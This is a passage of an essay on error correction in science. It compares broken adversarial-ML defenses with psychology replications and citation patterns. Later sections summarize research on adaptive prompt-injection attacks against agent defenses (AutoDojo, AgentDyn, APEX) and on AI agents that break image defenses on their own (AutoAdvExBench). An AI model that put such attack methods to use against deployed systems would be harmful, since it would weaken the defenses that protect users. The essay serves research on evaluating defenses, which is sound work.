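The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the usual critique, reply and rejoinder, and proposed adversarial collaboration instead. Opponents design a study together, preferably with a neutral arbiter, and agree in advance on what would count against each of them. In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once people earned about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) concluded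 in *Income and emotional well-being* that happiness leveled off only among the least happy people, roughly the bottom fifth. The older survey did not distinguish well between degrees of happiness, so it had mostly picked up this group's plateau.

A larger collaboration, the Cogitate Consortium (2025), tested two theories of consciousness in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature*. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a highly interconnected structure, which its supporters place mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Leading supporters of each theory agreed on the predictions beforehand. Researchers committed to neither theory then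 recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what someone sees? | At the back | At the front as well | At the back, but at the front only for some features |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the picture is visible, at the back | A burst at the front when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Lasting activity at the back, and generally no second burst |
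| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | Front and back, briefly | No lasting synchronization at the back, and some between front and back |

Each theory got some predictions right and failed on at least one that its supporters had considered important. This was more than most disputes in the field had produced, but it didn't end the argument. After the team announced its first results in June 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They complained, among other things, that the experiment had tested predictions with no real logical connection to the theory's core ideas. The agreement had bound only the people who made it, and Kahneman acknowledged in a 2022 lecture that even people in these collaborations seldom change their minds.

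A good defense paper already specifies much of what the consciousness researchers had to negotiate, so critics can test its claim without the developers' help. Designing the test jointly would be more useful when the claim is vague, as SABRE's claim about adaptive attacks was.

### Reproduction with the editor's help

The Institute for Replication, launched in 2022, is much less adversarial. Brodeur (2024), in *Institute for Replication*, describes its aim as changing norms by working with editors, original authors and replicators. Its largest project in psychology was a collaboration with the journal *Psychological Science*. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report on 67 teams that tried to reproduce 64 articles from 2024 and 2025:

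| | From the final data | From the raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Fully reproducible | 58.2% | 28.4% |
| Partly reproducible | 32.8% | 34.3% |
| Not reproducible | 9.0% | 37.3% |

(The percentages fit the 67 reports better than the 64 articles, since 39 of 67 is 58.2%.)

The final data are what researchers have left after cleaning their records, excluding some participants and constructing the variables they want. Authors often shared only these data, and raw data were fully available for fewer than half of the articles. The low figure for raw data therefore reflects missing files as well as wrong results. With clear instructions, 87.5% of packages were fully reproducible from the final data, compared with only about half of those with unclear instructions or none. The instructions may have helped, or may just have been a sign of careful work.

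The teams found a coding error or a reporting inconsistency in about 63% of cases. Most of these were minor, but about a quarter of all the reports identified at least one problem that could have affected the estimates or their interpretation. The teams did not need to be hostile to find such problems. Some also suspected that authors had changed their files after publication, so Brodeur and colleagues recommend archives that keep permanent versions, which would also have helped with SABRE.

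A cooperative team with a fixed protocol is good at finding differences between a paper and its code. But it would have reproduced the score of Ensemble Everything Everywhere and probably stopped there. To find the weakness, somebody had to suspect it and keep changing the attack. An attacker is more likely to do this, but a cooperative team could do it too if that were its assignment.

### Replicators who want to find nothing

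Hostile checkers may be biased toward finding failure. In *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019), Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien argued that replicators have as much freedom as original researchers and can use it to hide a real effect. This is called null hacking because it aims for a null result, meaning no significant effect.

Their example is a dispute over whether wording affects voter turnout. In 2011 Bryan and other co-workers had reported that asking people about being "a voter", instead of about voting, raised turnout by more than ten percentage points. Gerber and co-workers repeated the test with far more people during primary elections and found no effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien reanalyzed those data and concluded that choices in the replication's design and analysis had hidden the effect. Bryan was defending his own finding, so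 he had a stake too. Gerber and co-workers have reported further experiments with no effect.

The arithmetic supports the general worry. Suppose an effect is real and each reasonable analysis has a 90% chance of detecting it. A replicator who tries ten independent analyses and reports one that finds nothing will succeed

$$1-0.9^{10}\approx 65\%$$

of the time. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower. But a replicator has other ways to find nothing, such as a careless procedure or a noisy measurement, and these are hard to tell from honest mistakes. Preregistration offers limited protection, because someone can register a badly designed study and carry it out exactly as planned. People don't always follow the plan, either. In the *Psychological Science* project, 42 of the 50 articles with a preregistered study had departed from it, and 17 of those 42 didn't disclose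 any of their departures.

*Many Labs 5* (Ebersole et al., 2020) tested whether better plans would rescue replications that the original authors had criticized beforehand. It took ten such replications from the Reproducibility Project of 2015, nine of which had failed, revised their plans, put the new plans through expert review, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories each. The revisions made almost no difference for these ten. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the new ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. This doesn't rule out null hacking elsewhere, but it suggests that hostile design is not the main reason replications fail.

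### The quarrel over tone

Psychologists have also argued about how replicators should treat the original researchers. In 2014 a team failed to replicate a finding by Simone Schnall that people who feel clean judge moral wrongs less harshly. Schnall replied that most participants in the replication chose answers near the top of the scale, which left no room to show an effect. The replicators disagreed, and the argument spread to blogs, where people accused them of bullying. Kahneman responded with *A new etiquette for replication* (2014), which asked replicators to consult the original authors about their plans and to take the answers seriously.

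Two years later Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, wrote a column about critics who attacked colleagues on social media without peer review. In a leaked draft, she called this "methodological terrorism". The published version dropped the phrase but kept the complaint that public shaming was driving people out of the field. Gelman, one of the best-known critics, replied that people had turned to blogs because journals were reluctant to publish criticism.

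A checker's tone doesn't affect whether a mean of 3.47 is possible, but it can affect which work people get to check. Authors who fear humiliation have a reason to keep their data private or to refuse a review, as they can under ERROR. Carlini can be sharp too, as in his remark about defenses that undergraduates break. Still, almost all the teams whose defenses he helped to break in 2020 confirmed the results, which would be surprising in the kind of quarrel Fiske described.

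### When the motive stops mattering

When an attacker breaks a defense, it doesn't matter whether they wanted fame or disliked the developers, because anyone can check that the altered images fool the model. A replicator's null result can't be checked the same way. Readers can rerun the analysis, but they can't tell whether a better experiment would have found the effect.

I think this answer is right about the breaks in question, but it doesn't separate security from science as neatly as it seems to. In science, too, anyone can check an impossible mean, a duplicated image or a bug in a script, whatever the finder's motives, and a failed attack is as hard to check as a null result. The important difference is between showing people a particular fault and telling them that a search found nothing.

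A checker's motives matter when the evidence needs interpretation. The GRIM test can't distinguish a typing error from fraud, and a hostile reader may favor fraud as the explanation. With language models, an attacker who chooses the judge can make a useless answer count as a success. Even with images, people can disagree about whether an attack stayed within the limits stated for the defense.

Data analysis leaves room for interpretation, and there is some evidence that analysts' wishes affect their results. In *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration* (2024), Borjas and Breznau looked at 71 teams that had analyzed the same data on whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programs. Teams that favored immigration tended to report more positive effects, and teams that opposed it more negative ones. The researchers' opinions weren't randomly assigned, so other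 differences between the teams might explain part of the gap.

An experiment could test whether hostility matters by assigning checkers different motives. Organizers could give 20 defenses to two groups of specialists, with equal time and equal average pay. They would pay one group for every break and the other for correctly estimating the lowest accuracy that anyone in either group could demonstrate. A separate program would check all the altered pictures. If both groups lowered accuracy equally far, the results would depend on effort and skill rather than hostility. The organizers could run a parallel trial with psychology data, paying some analysts to overturn published findings and others to predict the results of large new replications. If the first group rejected more findings that later held up than the second did, hostility would be introducing a bias that no checking program could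 detect.

### Which defenses attackers choose, and what they call broken

Even if every individual break is valid, a collection of them can mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 defenses are much weaker than claimed. Attackers pick the 20 papers with the least plausible results and break 19. Their 95% success rate is accurate, but it is a poor guide to the other 80 defenses, of which only 41 are weak. Hostile checkers have good reason to choose this way, since two days of work are more likely to produce a break if the paper is suspicious.

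Attackers also have an easier time when developers release their code and trained models, so developers who release nothing may escape scrutiny, much as researchers who keep their data private avoid the data sleuths. And when an attack fails, the attacker has little to publish, so readers hear less about defenses that held. The nine defenses from 2018 are less affected, because Athalye and colleagues didn't pick them for looking weak.

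The word "broken" can also mislead, because it doesn't show how much protection was left. People use it for both k-Winners-Take-All and thermometer encoding. The robustness claims for both were badly wrong, but under attack, k-Winners-Take-All's accuracy fell to almost zero, while thermometer encoding's was still 30%.

A recent dispute in economics shows how much framing can influence readers who can't check the details. Pielke's *The Coming Replication Revolution* describes an anonymous, AI-assisted audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, whose estimates of inequality have been used to argue for a wealth tax. The audit listed 147 serious problems, but 94 were "major contested choices", meaning decisions that other economists might have made differently, and the auditor said none of the 147 overturned a paper's core result. Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed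 out that it appeared shortly before a vote on a wealth tax in California. The auditor published the full list of problems but not the code or data behind it, so readers had little to judge it by except the number of problems and their guesses about the auditor's motive.

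## How quickly are errors corrected?

A wrong result does less harm if people find out about it early. Adversarial machine learning should expose errors quickly because it has public code and stated claims to attack. But exposing an error doesn't ensure that later readers hear about it, or that researchers stop citing the result and avoid the same mistake in new papers.

### From publication to refutation

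Psychologists often wait years for a replication. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) collected 228 papers that had failed to replicate. On average, the original papers came out around 2007 and the failed replications around 2017. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* followed 98 papers from 2008 that the Reproducibility Project tried to replicate in 2015. The table compares these intervals with some from machine learning.

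| Claim | Published | Refuted or retested | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABRE | Conference in May 2024 | May 6, 2024 | Two weeks before the conference |
| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | August 2024 | Late 2024, with a corrected attack in 2025 | Under a year |
| Seven of the nine defenses from ICLR | 2018 | 2018 | Under a year |
| Thirteen defenses attacked by Tramèr and colleagues | About 2018 to 2020 | February 2020 | Up to about two years |
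| Neural recommender systems | 2015 to 2018 | 2019 | One to four years |
| Civil war prediction, with data leakage | 2016 | 2021 | Five years |
| Psychology papers in the Reproducibility Project | 2008 | 2015 | Seven years |
| Average psychology paper collected by Clark and colleagues | 2007 | 2017 | Ten years |

SABRE's developers knew earlier than the table suggests, because Carlini had sent them his second attack in late March, about two months before the conference.

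Each interval includes both the time before anyone checked and the time the check took. Image defenses are quick to check, and Carlini and three colleagues broke the thirteen defenses in two months. Cryptographers were able to study SIKE for eleven years before anyone found the idea needed to break it. In the civil war case, critics could have found the leak by reading the code, but for five years nobody did. Errors that involve no attacker can also be found quickly if the subject is urgent. DeGrave and colleagues exposed the shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

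A paper is retracted only when an editor or author acts on a criticism, so the timing varies. *Self-correction in science* distinguishes papers that were withdrawn soon after publication from those that lasted more than two years. A retraction can also come long after the first public criticism, so its date isn't directly comparable with the date a defense was broken.

The famous breaks are a selected sample, and they probably make the field look faster at correcting errors than it is. To build the AutoAdvExBench benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched ten years of papers and found 1,652 that seemed to be about defending against adversarial examples. They cite just over thirty published defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. Even if only half of the 1,652 papers proposed a defense, those thirty would be about one in 25. Some of the others may work, and many are variations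 on adversarial training, but most have probably never faced a serious public attack by an outsider.

Suppose that 100 defenses are much weaker than claimed, and that attackers break ten of them within a year and never test the rest. The typical time to a break is then under a year, but 90 of the 100 errors remain uncorrected. Selection also affects the psychology figures. The seven-year interval mostly reflects the organizers' decision to replicate papers from 2008, and replicators may prefer older papers that have had time to become famous.

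In his post on SABRE, Carlini guessed that hundreds or even thousands of people could break such defenses, and wondered why dozens weren't racing to do it. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to breaking the next one to appear at a top security conference.

### Citations after a refutation

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) studied 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than the ones that succeeded, and the gap hardly changed after the replications were published. Only 12% of about 2,000 later citations of 34 failed papers acknowledged the failure.

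They suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to interesting results, since experts who bet on the replications predicted fairly well which papers would fail. They couldn't test that explanation with their data.

Clark and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they compared papers that failed to replicate with their own expected citation trends instead of with papers that replicated. After the failed replication, the papers averaged 20.8 citations a year, 14% fewer than the 24.1 predicted without it, and the drop grew over time. The two findings are compatible, because a popular paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have more than a paper that replicated. But Clark and colleagues note that other criticism or changes in the field might have caused some of the decline.

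Other studies have found smaller effects or none:

- *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* estimated that failure reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to success, which was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3% of articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication attempt.
- Coupé and Reed, in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, matched 204 replicated economics studies with papers that had similar citation histories, and found no evidence of a penalty for a negative replication.
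- *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* looked at four prominent replications that many laboratories had run together. Clark and colleagues summarize its results as small declines in favorable citations and small increases in unfavorable ones.

*Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, 2026) is a larger test that draws on a library of more than 1,000 replications, but its results are still preliminary.

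The timing of a refutation limits how much good it can do. Let $F(t)$ be the share of its lifetime citations that a paper has received by time $t$, and let $d$ be the proportion by which a refutation reduces later citations. The share of lifetime citations that the refutation prevents is

$$d\,\big(1-F(t)\big).$$

Good Science Project's *Back and Forth on the Value of Replication* quotes an estimate by Dworkin that a typical paper gets about 2.5% of its citations in the first year, 7.5% in the second and 12% in each of the next three. That adds up to 46% after five years. If a refutation reduces later citations by 14%, it prevents about 7.6% of the total when it comes after five years, and 13.7% when it comes after one. Early breaks could therefore do nearly twice as much good, if researchers respond to them as psychologists do to failed replications. (Machine learning papers may also collect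 their citations faster, which would make early correction more valuable.)

Retraction has a stronger effect. *Self-correction in science* found that it cut citations to less than half in the following years, although retracted papers still received about two citations a year on average. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that other researchers cited 78% of the articles in its sample again after retraction, and that 30% had more citations after retraction than before. Such before-and-after comparisons depend on how long each period lasts. *Continued use of retracted papers* describes an earlier study that compared equal periods before and after retraction for 250 papers and found that citations fell for 96% of them.

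Nobody seems to have published a comparable citation count for broken defenses. Such a count would be easy to misread, because attack papers cite broken defenses to criticize them, and later defense papers may cite them as background. To interpret it, someone would have to read the citations and record which ones still relied on the original claim.

The closest example comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who mention a 2019 paper that attributed adversarial examples to real but fragile patterns in the data. A published critique of that paper has received 2% as many citations. But the dispute was about why adversarial examples exist, not whether a defense worked, and a critique can change people's minds without getting many citations.

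Machine learning conferences also make it hard to attach a correction to the original paper. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the largest conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a paper after acceptance, and no way for authors or trusted critics to add a correction. Conferences leave it to authors to withdraw their papers, which they rarely do even when they admit a mistake. A conference is also a temporary event, whereas a journal's editors can still act years later. The ICLR conference allows public comments, but few people see them and no independent expert checks them.

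Critics therefore tend to use blogs, social media or less prominent journals, or say nothing. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method whose paper has nearly 14,000 citations. Its second author has said publicly that the other author's results were not reproducible, but readers can learn this only by piecing together comments from several websites. Corrections can also be incomplete. When others found that a formula from a well-known OpenAI paper gave only a loose upper bound, Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no one who had checked how the error affected studies that used the formula.

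They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly anecdotal, and they have a stake in the conference track for refutations they propose. (Donoho, who credits easy checking for much of machine learning's progress, is one of the paper's authors.) Still, their account fits what happened with SABRE. Carlini couldn't get its missing code in time for the conference, even after asking the program chairs for help.

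### Making the same mistakes again

In his 2020 essay on the thirteen defenses, Carlini wrote that he had expected to find the field "undeniably" improved after two years, but gradient masking was still misleading developers. He suggested that the problem persisted because defenses are hard to evaluate, especially for people without a background in security, and because developers have little reason to try their best to break their own defenses. A successful attack would turn six months of work into a negative result that nobody would publish.

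His other explanation was a shortage of expert reviewers. Each of the main machine learning conferences was receiving between 50 and 100 defense papers. Suppose that a conference receives 75 flawed ones, and that each has a 5% chance of reaching no reviewer who could spot the flaw. The chance that at least one slips through is

$$1-0.95^{75}\approx 98\%,$$

and on average nearly four will. Occasional bad luck in assigning reviewers is therefore enough to keep broken defenses appearing, even if most reviewers have learned what to look for.

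Carlini also blamed reviewers for expecting too much. They tended to reject papers that claimed only limited protection under a restricted threat model, which encouraged developers to claim that their defenses worked everywhere. He admitted that he hadn't answered his own question about whether defenses were improving.

Publishing a warning doesn't ensure that people will heed it. Carlini and his co-authors explained in 2019 why no classifier can beat guessing once an attacker can turn every picture gray. The security conference that accepted SABRE in 2024 had accepted another paper with impossible figures the year before. According to Carlini, the 2023 paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 1 is already enough for an attacker to replace any picture with any other.

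Other fields are also slow to correct known errors. Information retrieval researchers had a published warning about weak baselines in 2009, but researchers on recommender systems were still using them a decade later. Defense developers have known about gradient masking since about 2016, but it still caused SABRE's high scores in 2024.

When the field moved to language models, many developers repeated an older mistake by testing their defenses on fixed collections of attack prompts, as Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025. Researchers working on image defenses had been warning against such tests for years.

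More recently, *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defenses against prompt injection in software agents by generating new attacks for them. On one benchmark, the new attacks succeeded roughly twice as often as fixed attacks against some defenses, although the success rate mostly stayed below 20%, and two other defenses were little affected. Most of the defenses that stopped the fixed attacks also stopped the agent from doing its job. With one filter, an agent completed 1.7% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 46.7% without the filter.

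*AgentDyn* (2026) argues that attackers have now fallen behind. Its authors designed attacks by hand for each scenario, and these succeeded at most 5.6% of the time against three models from 2025. But the success rates may be low only because the attacks were weak, as happened with many image defenses.

The same uncertainty affects *APEX* (October 2026), a defense for software agents. It reports that no attacks succeeded in its adaptive tests on two benchmarks. Its developers also tried AutoDojo on a third benchmark but left out the results because the generated attacks did little better than the original ones. They disclosed this and warned that the finding might not apply to other attacks or models. This is better than ignoring adaptive attacks, but readers would still benefit from seeing the numbers. Developers have largely accepted that they should attack their own defenses, but it is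 still hard to tell whether they have attacked them well enough.

### The price of an automated attack

A lack of willing experts would matter less if computers could attack defenses themselves. AutoAdvExBench tests whether an AI agent can break published image defenses on its own. Carlini and colleagues began with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code. They could run the code from 46 papers, which gave them 51 implementations because some papers had several.

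They gave the agent four tasks in order. It had to run the defended classifier, make it differentiable so that it had a usable gradient, carry out a one-step attack, and extend that into an attack with many steps. An attack counted as successful if it reduced accuracy to less than half of its original value. The best agent in the March 2025 version of the paper used Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Task | Implementations completed, out of 51 |
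|---|---|
| Run the classifier | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| One-step attack | 13 |
| Attack with many steps | 11 |

The final success rate was 21%. Most failures came before the agent attacked anything, often because it couldn't get complicated research code into a usable form. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. Agents did much better on 24 simplified defenses written as teaching exercises, and one broke 75% of them.

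The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model, so attempting all 51 implementations would cost at most about $190. An expert who needed two days for each would take 102 working days. But Carlini and colleagues warn that a successful attack in the benchmark is not a definitive break, because they may have simplified some defenses or used poor settings.

Scores had risen by July 2025, when Carlini and colleagues published a newer version. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, and several agents together broke 37%. No later scores seem to be available, and agents have improved a great deal since, so 37% probably doesn't reflect what they can do now. In March 2026, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI research agents had devised attacks on language models that outperformed existing methods.

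Attacks that take less work would mainly shorten the time before somebody checks a defense. They can't help much if the code is missing or won't run, which was the case for 165 of the 211 papers. Developers could fix this for new papers by releasing a working environment with the code, and conferences could then run an automated attack on every submission. A failed attack would be little evidence that a defense works unless the organizers knew how often the attacking agent broke weak defenses, and the same is true of human attackers.

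Automation can also help people find existing corrections. In *Did you know this study was replicated?*, Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler describe a system that uses a language model to help search for replications. Two people then check every entry. They have also built a plugin that links replications to the papers in a researcher's reference manager. A similar tool for defenses could warn authors before they cite a broken defense as if it worked.

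### Starting from the errors

On present evidence, adversarial machine learning is faster than other fields only at exposing errors, and only when someone decides to attack the defense. Nobody has measured whether researchers take these breaks into account in later papers, and conferences have few ways to make them do so. The history of gradient masking gives no reason to think that the field stops repeating its mistakes sooner than others do.

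A better dataset would start with the errors instead of the published corrections. Researchers could draw random samples of defense papers, applied machine learning papers and psychology papers from the same years. Specialists would attack every defense, check the applied papers for leakage, and run large replications of the psychology findings. For each claim that turned out to be wrong, the researchers would then look for the first public refutation. The main figure for each field would be

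$$\frac{\text{wrong claims refuted within } t \text{ years}}{\text{all wrong claims in the sample}} .$$

In the earlier example with 100 weak defenses, this figure would be 10% after one year, no matter how quickly the ten defenses were broken. Researchers would need to report the psychology figure with some caution, because even a large replication can give the wrong answer.

Researchers could then read a sample of later citations and record whether each one relied on the wrong claim or mentioned the refutation. They would also record the cause of each error, to see whether gradient masking became less common in newer defenses and whether leakage became less common in newer applied papers.

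FLoRA, the library of replications used in the preliminary citation study, could serve as a model for this part of the work. It contains more than 2,100 pairs of original and replication studies, although Weinerova and colleagues point out that these are not representative, because researchers don't randomly choose which studies to replicate. The *FLoRA Citation Impact Explorer* matches the pairs with citation records and aligns them by the year of the first replication, so users can compare citations before and after it.

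The FLoRA team has also planned a randomized trial of notifying preprint authors about replications of studies they cite. Researchers could run a similar trial for defenses by telling a random half of the authors who cite a broken defense about the break, then checking which authors revise their papers. If the notified authors corrected their claims far more often than the others, the main obstacle would be that people don't hear about breaks, which better tools could fix. If notification made little difference, conferences would probably have to require corrections.
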